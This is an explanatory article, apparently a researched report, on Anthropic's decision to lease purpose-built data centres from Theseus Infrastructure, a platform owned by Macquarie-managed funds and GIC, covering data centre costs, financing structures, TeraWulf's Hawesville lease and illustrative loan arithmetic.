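# Anthropic's decision to rent rather than own its Theseus Infrastructure data centres

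## What does an AI data centre cost, and which parts can be rented?

Theseus Infrastructure is a company that will develop and operate data centres and lease them to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models. Anthropic announced it on 10 August 2026 with the two investors behind it, Macquarie Asset Management and GIC. A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. AI developers need very large ones because training a model and serving its users take a lot of computing capacity, or compute.

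Anthropic will rent rather than try to raise the money to build its own data centres. How much difference this makes depends on what each part of a data centre costs, how long it lasts, and who besides the user is willing to own it.

Anthropic sells access to Claude to businesses, software developers and consumers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its revenue at $16.3bn for the first half of 2026, a figure from the prospectus that the company first filed on 26 October. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

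Macquarie Asset Management is part of the Australian financial group Macquarie. It manages money for clients, much of it from institutions such as pension funds, and invests a good part of it in infrastructure. The joint press release from Macquarie (2026) therefore names "funds managed by" the firm, not the firm itself, as co-owner of Theseus.

GIC manages Singapore's foreign reserves. The state set it up in 1981, and it now has more than 2,500 staff and investments in over 40 countries, ranging from shares and government bonds to property and infrastructure.

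### The layers

The industry measures data centres by electricity use rather than floor space. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), would serve around a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

Land is the cheapest layer. Bloomberg's research arm priced a 1 GW data centre at Abilene, Texas, at $30.7bn, of which the site accounts for only $0.18bn, according to IT之家's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026), a Chinese news report. Access to electricity makes a site valuable. Van Nieuwerburgh's lecture slides, *Data Centers* (2026), put the average wait for a grid connection at four years. In some markets it takes ten years or more to procure power, according to CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026), and operators there are turning to gas turbines and other on-site generation. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data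 Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) describes a sharply widening gap between the prices of land with power and land without it.

On top of the land and the grid connection come the building and its cooling. A rack, the cabinet that holds servers, used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts. A rack of current AI machines draws well over 100. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so engineers pipe liquid directly to the chips, and many older data centres would need extensive rebuilding before they could house such equipment. These first layers together form the shell: land, building, power connection and cooling, or everything except the computers. (Builders often use the word more narrowly, for the bare structure.)

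The shell houses the accelerators, chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. They are mounted in servers, and a fast network joins the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one job. In Van Nieuwerburgh's slides, servers with GPUs account for 70% of the spending on computing equipment and networking for 15%. Storage, ordinary processors and racks make up the rest.

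The last two layers are running costs. One is electricity, and the other is operating the site, which means paying for technicians, repairs, water and property tax.

### What a gigawatt costs

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, gives the clearest breakdown of costs. For a 200 MW campus, the facility costs $2.2bn, the extra power infrastructure $0.4bn and the computing equipment $5.6bn. Five such campuses make a gigawatt and cost $41bn, of which about $13bn is for the facilities and power infrastructure and $28bn is for the computing equipment, or $13m and $28m per megawatt.

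Other estimates for the shell are both higher and lower than this one. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* cites a range of $8.9m to $23.3m per MW, excluding chips, from Cushman & Wakefield's 2026 guide to the United States and Canada. Power infrastructure is the largest item, at 21% of the cost of a new build, compared with 17% for the structure and groundwork. CBRE gives $14m to $16m per MW for the most demanding projects. Cushman & Wakefield found that costs have risen by an average of 21% since late 2024, against general inflation of roughly 5%. Switchgear, the equipment that controls and isolates electrical circuits, has risen 60% in price since the end of 2021.

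The totals vary much more, partly because "a gigawatt" can refer to the power used by the servers or by the whole site. Cooling and other overheads use some of a site's power, so a site that draws 1 GW runs less than 1 GW of servers. Epoch AI's November 2025 estimate was $44bn per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30bn per gigawatt drawn by the whole site. The Abilene figure of $30.7bn looks low beside Van Nieuwerburgh's $41bn, and it needs some caution because the ten items that IT之家 lists add up to only $29.1bn. The highest estimate, $60bn to $80bn, comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* repeats his range.

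Computers probably account for about two thirds of the cost of building and equipping an AI data centre. Their share is 68% in both Van Nieuwerburgh's and Epoch AI's breakdowns, while chips and servers make up 56% of the cost at Abilene. Tully, writing in Fortune, puts GPUs "and other gear" at around 80%, which is higher than the itemised estimates support. A breakdown by the stockbroker Bernstein, which appears in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, attributes close to a third of the spending to mechanical and electrical systems, leaving less than 80% for computers.

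Four fifths is about right for something else, the cost per year, because the layers wear out at very different speeds. Van Nieuwerburgh's slides give GPUs a useful life of four to six years and power conversion equipment 30 to 35. Land does not wear out at all. To compare such things, Epoch AI turns each purchase into an equal yearly charge that repays the price, with a return on the money, over the life of the asset. For an asset with a life of n years and a required return of r, the formula is:

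yearly charge = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Epoch AI's model puts the annual cost at 24 cents per dollar spent on servers and 13 cents per dollar spent on the facility. If the required return is around 8%, these rates imply that the servers last a little over five years and the facility about twelve, which is a cautious assumption for a building whose electrical plant may last 30. Applying the same rates to Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for a one-gigawatt data centre gives $6.7bn a year for the computing equipment and $1.7bn for the shell. The equipment therefore makes up four fifths of the annual cost, compared with two thirds of the upfront cost.

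Electricity is a small part of the yearly cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers running at 71% of capacity on average and a 14% overhead for cooling and other uses. For 1 GW of servers, that comes to about $0.6bn a year. The total yearly cost in the model, including staff, maintenance and tax, is $8.5bn. This total depends far more on how long the chips last than on the cost of electricity. It rises to about $13bn if they last only three years and falls to $7bn if they last seven. The building will probably outlast several generations of chips, which becomes a problem for its owner if demand for AI weakens.

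### Who pays, and for what

Capital expenditure is money that a company spends on assets it will own and use for years. Building a data centre takes a very large amount of it, which comes from equity and debt. Equity comes from owners, who take the first losses and keep whatever profit is left after everyone else has been paid. Debt comes from lenders, who receive interest and have to be repaid before the owners. If a shell costs $10bn, funded by $3bn of equity and $7bn of debt, and later sells for $8bn, the lenders recover their $7bn in full and the owners get back $1bn of their $3bn.

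Renting spares the tenant the capital expenditure, but over the years the rent has to cover the landlord's interest and loan repayments and leave its owners a profit.

One company doesn't have to own all the layers. A Bank of America executive interviewed in Gombar's *Bank of America's 'Robust' AI Data Center Deal Pipeline* divides the bank's work into separate lines of business for buildings, power supply and compute equipment. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, developers, infrastructure funds and property companies supply the equity for data centres, while banks and private credit funds (which lend investors' money outside the banking system) supply much of the debt. A company that needs compute can arrange the ownership and financing in four basic ways.

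A company can own the whole data centre. The hyperscalers, the few technology companies that run the largest clouds, used to work mainly this way. The owner pays the full $41bn for each gigawatt, decides what goes into the building and when to replace it, and keeps whatever the site is worth at the end. Few companies can afford this for long. Capital expenditure at Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from about $97bn in 2020 to more than $400bn in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections of over $800bn for 2026, which would for the first time exceed the cash their businesses bring in.

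A second possibility is for the tenant to lease the shell from a landlord and own the chips. On the Brookings figures, the landlord pays $13bn per gigawatt and the tenant pays $28bn, so leasing removes only about a third of the tenant's initial cost. The shell lasts longer than the chips, which suits investors who want steady income over decades. CBRE expects average rents above $215 per kilowatt a month for requirements of 250 to 500 kilowatts, or about $2.6m per megawatt a year. Tenants who take hundreds of megawatts negotiate separately, so this figure is at best a rough guide to the rent for a whole campus.

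The company can also lease both. In this arrangement, a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own particular assets and borrow against them, buys the accelerators and rents them out, while the shell may have a different landlord. The March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) compares this with aircraft leasing, but notes that an airliner has a long working life, while better chips can make an accelerator obsolete within a few years. The accelerator's owner therefore has less time to earn the money back and less certainty about its resale value, so a sensible lessor will want a higher rent.

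Finally, it can buy compute from a cloud provider, which supplies the building, chips, power and staff and charges for the use of running machines. The provider may itself rent the shell from a landlord. Young AI companies have relied on this route because investors will finance a building more readily for a tenant like Microsoft than for a newcomer. Van Nieuwerburgh says they are in effect using the hyperscalers' creditworthiness to get infrastructure. Anthropic's accounts reflect this reliance. According to Tully, its capital expenditure was only $482m in the first half of 2026, while its compute cost $5.6bn in the second quarter alone.

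Finished compute is the most convenient of the four, but it is very expensive on short contracts. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the price at about $40bn per gigawatt a year on deals of three to six months. On contracts of five years or more, the price is between a quarter and just under half of that, or roughly $10bn to $20bn. Even the low end is above the $8.5bn a year that Epoch AI calculates for a hyperscaler that owns and runs its own site, though the two sources may define a gigawatt differently.

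Much of the price gap between short and long contracts probably reflects the provider's risk. A five-year contract spares the provider from having to find another customer after three months, especially if it is take-or-pay, meaning that the customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. An ordinary building lease has much the same effect, since the tenant owes rent even if the hall is empty. Anthropic has accepted such terms on a large scale. Tully counts 70% of the seven infrastructure contracts in Anthropic's October filing, by value, as non-cancellable.

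## What did Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC agree?

The companies' joint press release of 10 August 2026 appears to be their only account of the deal. It covers who will own Theseus and who will rent from it, but almost none of the commercial terms. The contracts are private, and some may not have existed at the time, since the companies announced a partnership "to establish" Theseus.

The investors' law firm also described the partnership as still to be formed. Simpson Thacher's *Macquarie Asset Management and GIC to Form Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) lists lawyers for mergers and acquisitions, tax, executive pay, antitrust and intellectual property, but none for real estate or lending. That team is better suited to founding a company, with managers to hire and pay, than to buying land or negotiating a construction loan. This is weak evidence, because investors often use other firms for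 those jobs.

### Who owns, finds and runs the data centres

Funds managed by Macquarie will own "the platform" together with GIC. Infrastructure investors use "platform" to mean a company that develops a series of similar assets. The release mentions no share for Anthropic, so the two investors appear to own all of Theseus. They have not disclosed how they divide ownership or which of them makes the final decisions.

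Macquarie and GIC have both invested in data centres before. Macquarie bought the developer Aligned Data Centers in 2018, according to ai-CIO's *Anthropic, GIC, Macquarie Team Up on Data Center Development*, and GIC has invested in Vantage Data Centers and in a joint venture with Equinix and a Canadian pension investor. Aligned had two working sites and 85 MW when it started out under Macquarie. It grew to 50 data centres with over 5 GW, including some not yet built, and Macquarie's sale of the company valued it at about $40bn, according to Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised on the sale. That is roughly $8bn per gigawatt, well below Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $13bn for a shell, so much of the 5 GW had presumably not been built.

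GIC also owns shares in Anthropic, its future tenant. In February 2026, GIC and the investment firm Coatue led a $30bn funding round that valued Anthropic at $380bn (GIC, 2026). GIC had also invested in the previous round, and a further announcement covers the next one, in May (GIC, 2026). A high rent would benefit GIC as a landlord but hurt it as a shareholder. If Anthropic ran into serious trouble, both investments would suffer.

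All three companies will "identify and develop new sites" together, so Anthropic will help choose the locations and presumably the design, since the buildings have to suit its machines. The search starts in the United States, and the companies have not ruled out other countries later. They evidently still had sites to find in August. Because grid connections take a long time, Theseus may need land that already has power, or its own generators, to open any sites soon.

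Theseus will also operate the data centres. The companies don't specify whether that includes looking after the computers or only the buildings, with their power supply, cooling and security.

### Who puts in the money

Macquarie says the investors will "fund the majority of the equity for each project". That could mean anything from just over half of the equity to nearly all of it, and equity usually covers less of a project's cost than debt does.

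If Theseus built the shell of a one-gigawatt data centre for $13bn and borrowed 70% of the cost (the 70% is an assumption), lenders would provide $9.1bn and owners $3.9bn. Macquarie's funds and GIC would meet their promise with a little over $1.95bn, or 15% of the total cost. Somebody else would have to provide up to $1.95bn of equity, which is about four times Anthropic's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026.

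The minority owner could be Anthropic, another pension or infrastructure fund that invests alongside the first two, or a local developer who contributes land and permits in return for a stake. The wording would allow any of these, because the investors own "the platform" but promise a majority only "for each project". Infrastructure companies commonly put each site into its own special-purpose vehicle, so an outside partner can hold a minority of one site without owning any of the parent company. If Anthropic took such a stake, it would own part of a building it rents.

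Several reports of the announcement omitted this qualification. In *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, Dina (2026) wrote for The Next Web that Anthropic will not own the data centres, "will not build them, and will not fund them", though the article correctly gives the investors' share as a majority a few paragraphs later. ai-CIO reported that the investors would own and fund the partnership, without the word "majority", and Telecompaper's headline, *Anthropic brings in Macquarie, GIC to fund new data centres*, also omits it. Bloomberg's report, which ran as Business Standard's *Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC form partnership to build AI data centres* (2026), was closer to the original, with "a bulk of the equity". Talwani (2026), in *MAM, GIC partner to deliver Anthropic data centres at scale*, repeated the companies' phrase.

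Dina may turn out to be right about Anthropic's cash, but the release contains no statement on whether Anthropic will invest. The claim that Anthropic will not build is hard to reconcile with its part in developing the sites.

A tenant can also support a project without paying for construction, by guaranteeing some of the landlord's obligations. This costs the tenant nothing unless the landlord fails to pay. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic has done this elsewhere, guaranteeing up to $500m of an American data centre provider's contract to buy power. A stronger third company can also provide credit support, which is a promise to pay if the tenant or borrower does not. According to Business Standard, Google's backing helped Anthropic to get a $35bn loan for leasing chips at five data centres. The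 Theseus announcement names no guarantor, so the deal may have no guarantees or the guarantees may be private.

### How far the deal binds Anthropic

Theseus will lease the data centres to Anthropic "under long-term agreements". The plural suggests a separate lease for each site, though one site could also have several. The companies don't say how many years the leases will last, but Anthropic's other contracts offer a rough guide. In the October filing, Global Data Center Hub found initial terms of 20 years for some power and data centre arrangements, and five years for the chips that Anthropic leases from Broadcom. A lease on a new building would normally be closer to 20 years, because the owner needs a long time to earn back the cost.

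It is also unclear whether Anthropic had agreed to rent anything by 10 August. The release gives no minimum number of sites or megawatts, so Anthropic may have promised to take a fixed amount of capacity or only agreed to consider the sites that the partners find. Investors would find it much easier to raise money if Anthropic had promised to take a fixed amount. The companies also do not mention exclusivity, so Anthropic seems free to rent from other landlords, as it already does.

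Anthropic will be the "anchor tenant" of these sites. An anchor tenant is the main tenant, whose lease makes a building worth financing. The term normally implies that there may be other tenants, but Dina described the data centres as "dedicated to Anthropic alone".

Nothing in the announcement prevents Theseus from letting spare space to other tenants. The release uses the word "dedicated" in its headline and says each facility will be purpose-built for Anthropic's needs, which gives some support to the view that Anthropic will be the only tenant. Anthropic may well fill every hall, but a building designed around one company can still have space left over. A second tenant would give the investors modest protection if Anthropic failed, though it would leave Anthropic less room to expand on the same site.

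The one cost that Anthropic openly accepts, apart from the rent, is any increase in consumers' electricity prices that the sites cause.

### What the companies did not disclose

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a similar plan to build data centres with Fluidstack, a company that develops and operates them. It gave details of that plan (Anthropic, 2025) but released little about Theseus nine months later.

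| | Fluidstack, November 2025 | Theseus, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $50bn | "significant capital investment" |
| Places | Texas and New York, with more to come | United States at first |
| Opening dates | During 2026 | None |
| Construction jobs | About 2,400 | "Thousands", together with permanent jobs |
| Permanent jobs | About 800 | No separate figure |
| Executives quoted | The heads of both companies | None |

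Job forecasts in press releases are too loose to support an estimate of the programme's size, though the promise of thousands of jobs would fit one about as large as Fluidstack's. Bloomberg didn't establish the size either. The companies shared no details on planned spending or the scale of the projects, according to Business Standard. They may have had none to share, since a company that is still looking for land can't say how many megawatts the local grid will supply or what the building will cost.

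The rent is also secret, as is usual for a commercial lease. Without knowing the rent and the length of the leases, nobody outside the deal can work out what Theseus will cost Anthropic or what return the investors expect.

The companies also did not say who will provide the accelerators. If Theseus bought the computers too, its owners and lenders would need to raise about three times as much money as for the shells alone, most of it for short-lived equipment.

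Theseus will probably supply only shells. The companies refer to "data center infrastructure" and never mention chips or servers, and the investors' earlier data centre companies mostly rented out space and power. In a later filing, from October, Anthropic says it aims to secure data centre capacity early "while deferring larger accelerator investments", as quoted by Global Data Center Hub. Under this approach, which it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases accelerators itself and houses them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate. A landlord like Theseus would fit well into that plan. But the filing describes Anthropic's general strategy and doesn't give the terms agreed with Theseus, which could still finance chips at some sites.

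### Since August

Nearly four months after the announcement, there seems to be no further public news of Theseus, including any site, building permit, loan or chief executive. Neither investor appears to have published how much it has committed. This is not surprising for a developer at this stage, because land buyers often keep their plans quiet so that sellers don't raise the price, and a large construction loan usually requires a site and a signed lease.

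Anthropic's October prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), was an obvious place to disclose more about the agreement. It came with 33 exhibits, which Rijo (2026) describes by group in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. They include a chip lease, a credit agreement and two office leases, but Rijo lists no contract with Theseus.

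Anthropic may still have signed a contract with Theseus by then, because American rules allow companies to leave out many contracts made in the ordinary course of business. Rijo lists no contract with Fluidstack either, although Global Data Center Hub reports that the filing names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. According to the filing, the first Anthropic Direct facility opened in 2026. It is almost certainly not a Theseus building, since Theseus was still looking for sites in August.

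Press accounts of the filing describe partners whose work resembles Theseus's intended role. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that outside companies will secure the land, power and facilities for Anthropic Direct and then manage the data centres. Anthropic began signing commitments and leases for Anthropic Direct around 30 September, with $125.2bn of rent over five years. Five years matches the term of Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom and would be very short for a new building, so this sum probably includes little or no rent for Theseus.

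## How does a tenant's promise to pay rent get a data centre built?

Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC have not published how Theseus will finance its data centres. The joint release from Macquarie names no lender, interest rate or amount of debt. Theseus will probably follow the usual method for a building designed for one tenant, in which the developer signs the tenant first and then borrows most of the construction cost against the future rent.

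TeraWulf, an American bitcoin miner that has moved into data centres, is using this method at Hawesville, Kentucky, where it is building a campus for Anthropic. As a listed company, it has to disclose much more than Theseus does. It is also a riskier borrower than Theseus, which is owned by Macquarie's funds and GIC, so its experience is a better guide to the order of events than to Theseus's borrowing costs.

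### From a site to a finished building

The developer first needs land with a firm supply of power. In its second-quarter earnings call, TeraWulf (2026) warned that investors too often treat a place in the queue for a grid connection as available power. At Muskie, another of its Kentucky sites, it has arrangements for 1 GW of electric service, and the local utility expects to deliver the first power in late 2028. Lenders seldom finance a site that has no tenant, so developers mostly use their own money at this stage and may lose it. TeraWulf spent $6m on such sites in the second quarter of 2026.

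TeraWulf (2026) announced the purchase of the Hawesville site in February and Anthropic's lease on 6 July. The lease runs for 20 years, covers about 401 MW of power for computers and should bring in about $19bn. It also has two five-year renewal options, according to 金融界's *TeraWulf(WULF.US)拟融资35亿美元建设AI数据中心 首次进军杠杆贷款市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Anthropic signed more than a year before the first halls are due to open, which gave TeraWulf a signed lease to show lenders.

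The developer then usually moves the site, the lease and the building contracts into a special-purpose vehicle, which borrows the money. Its lenders have first claim on the building and the rent, but normally no claim on the developer's other property. TeraWulf has such a subsidiary, WULF Compute, for its Lake Mariner campus in New York State. At the end of June 2026, the subsidiary held about $1.9bn in cash, separate from the parent's $1.2bn.

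The owners put in their equity before the loan or alongside it, so that they have money to lose if the project stops halfway. TeraWulf plans to put about $1bn into Hawesville and raise about $5bn by selling bonds, according to *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a December report in the Financial Times. Owners can also contribute their equity in stages, as TeraWulf arranged to do for a joint venture at Abernathy, Texas, according to *TeraWulf Expands AI Infrastructure With $9.5 Billion Fluidstack Joint Venture* (The Energy Mag, 2025).

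A construction lender pays out the loan in instalments as the work advances. The building earns nothing until it is finished, so the budget has to include the interest. A $900m loan at 6%, drawn evenly over two years, builds up about $54m in interest before the first rent arrives.

TeraWulf is selling bonds before it builds, which is less common. This secures all the money at once, but the borrower owes interest on the full amount from the first day. WULF Compute financed Lake Mariner the same way, and about $0.4bn of its cash in June was in accounts reserved for interest and debt payments. TeraWulf paid $125.7m of interest in the second quarter, mostly the first half-yearly payment on those bonds, while its revenue was $44.8m.

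Builders hand over a large campus one hall at a time, after testing the power and cooling. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf had to agree later dates for two buildings because electricians were scarce and the design kept changing to suit the tenant's newest machines. It hired a second electrical contractor and planned for about 1,000 electricians at the peak. When a building is late, the landlord keeps paying interest while it waits for the rent to start. If the $900m loan financed a building with a rent of $90m a year, each month of delay would cost $4.5m in interest and postpone $7.5m of rent.

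Rent normally begins when the tenant can start using a hall. This date, called the lease commencement, also determines when the lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet.

A finished building with a paying tenant is a much safer investment than a construction site, so the owners can replace the construction loan with long-term bonds, usually at a lower interest rate. If they borrow more than they owe on the old loan, they can keep the difference. Owners can also use a new loan for the same purpose. In July 2026 a subsidiary of QTS, a data centre operator backed by the investment firm Blackstone, was seeking a $1bn loan to repay data centre debt and pay a dividend, according to 金融界.

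### An illustrative 100-megawatt building

Suppose a landlord builds a 100 MW shell for $1.2bn and lets it for 20 years at $90m a year, or 7.5% of its cost. These figures are invented and don't describe Theseus. The landlord borrows $900m at 6% and its owners put in the other $300m. After $54m of annual interest, $36m of the rent is left, a 12% return on the owners' money before loan repayments and running costs.

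Without debt, the owners would have put in $1.2bn and earned 7.5%. Borrowing raises their return because the building yields 7.5% and the loan costs 6%, and they keep the difference on the $900m they borrowed.

At an interest rate of 8%, the owners pay $72m in interest and keep $18m, a 6% return on their equity. They would have earned a higher return without a loan. Each extra percentage point of interest costs them $9m a year, or three percentage points of return on their $300m, and at 10% the lenders would receive the entire rent.

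The loan also has to be repaid. The formula that turns a purchase price into an equal yearly charge also gives the fixed yearly payment that covers the interest and repays the loan over 20 years.

| $m a year | Interest at 6% | Interest at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 90 | 90 |
| Interest in the first year | 54 | 72 |
| Left for the owners before repayments | 36 (12%) | 18 (6%) |
| Level payment that clears the loan in 20 years | 78.5 | 91.7 |
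| Left after that payment | 11.5 (3.8%) | −1.7 |

At 8% the rent doesn't cover the payment, so no prudent lender would offer $900m on these terms. Lenders want a margin of safety. If they required rent of 1.25 times the yearly payment (an assumed figure), they would lend about $826m at 6% but only $707m at 8%. Higher rates reduce the owners' return and force them to find more equity, here about $120m more.

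A landlord who hasn't yet signed a lease can ask for more rent. To keep the 12% return at an interest rate of 8%, it would need $108m a year, or 9% of the cost, so future tenants would bear much of the increase. But if the landlord has already agreed the rent and not yet fixed the interest rate, it bears the loss, unless it has bought protection in the financial markets. TeraWulf has been in roughly this position since July, when it signed Anthropic's lease. It had still not priced its bonds in early December.

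In November 2026, Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reported that investors feared rising interest rates could make debt unaffordable for several data centre developers. Faisal adds that investors have become choosier about AI debt in particular, which raises borrowing costs even where general interest rates don't change.

A fixed-rate bond protects the landlord from rising interest rates until the bond matures and has to be refinanced. Interest on a floating-rate loan moves with the market. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power rather than empty buildings, borrowed $3.1bn this way in May 2026, at 4.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate.

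### Why lenders look at the tenant

If the tenant of an ordinary office block leaves, the landlord can look for many kinds of replacement. Few companies could use 100 MW of computing space, and fewer still would want space built to another company's design. For as long as the loan lasts, the lender therefore depends mainly on one tenant's ability to pay.

The length of the lease therefore matters. In the example, 20 years of payments clear the debt at 6% interest. If the lease lasted only ten years, the same payments would leave about $578m of the $900m outstanding. The lender would then need the tenant to renew, or somebody else to rent or buy a ten-year-old data centre. An option to renew gives the lender little protection, because the tenant can decline it.

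The tenant's credit determines how much the promise is worth. Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay, and call the upper grades investment grade. Bonds below that level are called high-yield, because they must pay more interest to find buyers. Many insurers and pension funds can hold few or none of them. So a landlord with a highly rated tenant can borrow from more lenders and at lower interest rates, even though the tenant isn't the borrower.

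Anthropic had not obtained an investment-grade rating by early December 2026. Its stock market listing in November raised about $81bn, which should help it get one, but Faisal reports that Blackstone had told investors the rating might not follow immediately. The structure of the Hawesville bonds rests partly on the expectation that Anthropic will get the rating in the near term, according to The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026).

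In the meantime, credit support lets lenders judge the lease largely by the guarantor's finances. At Hawesville, Google has guaranteed the rent, for a fee, until Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects to happen in 2028. The last halls should open in the first half of that year, so the guarantee may cover some buildings for only a few months. Lenders value it mainly as protection in case Anthropic doesn't get the rating.

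Credit support of this kind does not ensure that the building gets finished. Moadel (2026), in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*, points out that Google's guarantee starts only when the last hall under each lease is ready, which leaves TeraWulf and its lenders with the risk of delays and cost overruns. This is probably one reason TeraWulf is still selling high-yield bonds, even with a company as rich as Google guaranteeing the rent.

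Credit support can also take longer to arrange than the lease. Riot Platforms (2026), another bitcoin miner, announced in August that it had leased 191 MW at Rockdale, Texas, to an unnamed "leading frontier AI lab". Riot took an interim loan of $573m from Morgan Stanley to start development while it finalised an investment-grade guarantee.

### How the example compares with real deals

The invented cost of $12m per megawatt is realistic. TeraWulf's latest estimate for Lake Mariner is $9.1m per megawatt, and it expected $8m to $10m at Abernathy. The $6bn it now plans to raise for Hawesville comes to about $15m per megawatt. Moadel puts development costs there at $4bn to $4.5bn, or $10m to $11m per megawatt. Some of the difference is presumably interest during construction, fees and cash reserves, though the project may also have become more expensive. In July TeraWulf was planning to borrow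 only about $3.5bn, which was for the first phases, according to later accounts.

The rent in the invented example, $0.9m per megawatt a year, is much too low. Anthropic's $19bn over 20 years averages $950m a year, or $2.4m per megawatt. The unnamed tenant at Rockdale will pay almost exactly the same rate, at $9.1bn over 20 years for 191 MW.

An average exaggerates the difference, because rents of this kind usually rise every year. Riot Platforms doesn't state the yearly increase, but we can estimate it from the contract's total value, which is $9.1bn over 20 years, or $16.1bn over 30 if the tenant takes both extensions. A rent that grows by 3% a year fits both totals, and would start at about $340m a year, or $1.8m per megawatt. If Anthropic's rent at Hawesville grows at the same pace, it starts at about $710m a year.

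| | Example | Hawesville, as planned in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per MW | $12m | About $15m |
| Share of cost met by debt | 75% | 83% |
| Interest rate | 6% | Not yet set |
| First-year rent per MW | $0.9m | About $1.8m (estimate) |
| First-year rent as a share of cost | 7.5% | About 12% (estimate) |

An interest rate of 6% also looks slightly low for a developer like TeraWulf. Its finance chief, Patrick Fleury, put the yield on the company's first project bond at about 7%. Theseus might borrow for less, given its owners' experience and resources, though its lenders will have to judge the same tenant.

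Part of the higher rent goes on running costs. Riot Platforms expects to keep between 80% and 90% of its rent after operating the site, and TeraWulf is aiming for about 85% in the long term. If the invented landlord had to spend 15% of its rent on running costs, it would have $76.5m left, slightly less than the yearly payment on its loan even at 6%. The example therefore works only if the tenant pays the running costs or the landlord leaves part of the debt to refinance at the end.

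The returns look better at Hawesville. If running costs take 15% of an opening rent of $710m, about $600m remains. Interest at 7% on $5bn of debt takes $350m, leaving $250m in the first full year, a 25% return on TeraWulf's $1bn of equity. If the debt were repaid in equal payments of interest and principal over 20 years, the owners would have about $130m left, or 13%. At 9% interest, they would have only about $50m. TeraWulf's return is more sensitive to interest rates than the invented landlord's because TeraWulf borrows five dollars for each dollar of equity, while the landlord borrows three.

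These returns are generous if the building opens on time and Anthropic pays for 20 years. They partly reward TeraWulf for buying a site with power before it had a customer. TeraWulf also earns a high return on money it spends for tenants. At Lake Mariner it is contributing about $150m to fitting out the halls and expects over $300m of extra rent over ten years. If the tenant pays this in equal instalments, it is in effect borrowing from its landlord at about 15% a year. Theseus's investors may accept lower returns than TeraWulf, and Anthropic would have good reason to choose a landlord that does. This is a guess, because no Theseus rent has been disclosed.

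### What Macquarie and GIC want from a data centre

Infrastructure funds have traditionally bought assets such as toll roads, airports and electricity networks, which people keep using even in bad years. A data centre with a 20-year lease offers similarly long and predictable income, and a rent that rises by 3% a year gives some protection against inflation. However, the data centre has only one customer, while a toll road has thousands.

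Besides collecting rent, a developer can make money by creating a building that is worth more than it cost. Once the invented data centre is open and earning $90m a year, a cautious investor might accept a yield of 6% and pay $1.5bn for it. The owners would repay the $900m loan and have $600m left, twice what they put in. But if interest rates rose and buyers wanted a yield of 9%, they would pay only $1bn, and the owners would lose two thirds of their $300m even though the tenant had paid every month's rent.

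The developer TeraWulf, for example, invested about $450m in the Abernathy joint venture and agreed in July 2026 to sell its share for about $530m. TeraWulf calculates that profit as a yearly return of 20%.

Macquarie did the same on a far larger scale with Aligned Data Centers, which grew from two sites to 50 data centres and was valued at $40bn when it was sold. The sale shows that Macquarie can build up a data centre company and find a buyer for it. Many infrastructure funds have to return their investors' money after a set number of years, so they need to plan for a sale from the beginning. We can't tell from the valuation how much Macquarie's investors earned, because a valuation normally includes a company's debts, and growing that much takes a great deal of new money.

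GIC has less reason to sell. It invests Singapore's reserves and describes its approach as long-term. In September 2025, GIC and a subsidiary of Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund led a $1.6bn investment in the Asia-Pacific business of Vantage Data Centers. Both were already shareholders in Vantage (Vantage Data Centers, 2025). Boon Chin Hau, who heads infrastructure investment at GIC, attributed the decision to growing demand for data centres. Some of the money was for a campus of more than 300 MW in Johor, Malaysia, which would bring Vantage's existing and planned capacity in the region to 1 GW. GIC was therefore paying for expansion as well as for a share of the rent from finished buildings.

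Theseus lets Macquarie and GIC develop new sites with a tenant already interested, which removes much of the risk that TeraWulf took at Hawesville. Macquarie's funds may later need to sell while GIC prefers to stay invested. A new owner would normally have to honour the existing leases, so Anthropic would stay in its buildings at the agreed rent but might have a landlord it didn't choose.

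## What does Anthropic still pay for and answer for as a tenant?

Anthropic will have costs besides rent at a Theseus site. A data centre tenant normally pays for the electricity it uses, and Anthropic has also promised to offset the effect of its data centres on other people's electricity bills. It also has to protect its models in a building someone else owns, and it may have to leave when the lease ends.

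### The electricity price pledge

On 11 February 2026, six months before it announced Theseus, Anthropic promised to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause. Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, reported that the company would pay the full cost of the electricity its data centres use, and Dina later wrote that it "covers the local electricity bill". Both descriptions are misleading, because any large customer pays for its own power and Anthropic has not offered to pay its neighbours' bills.

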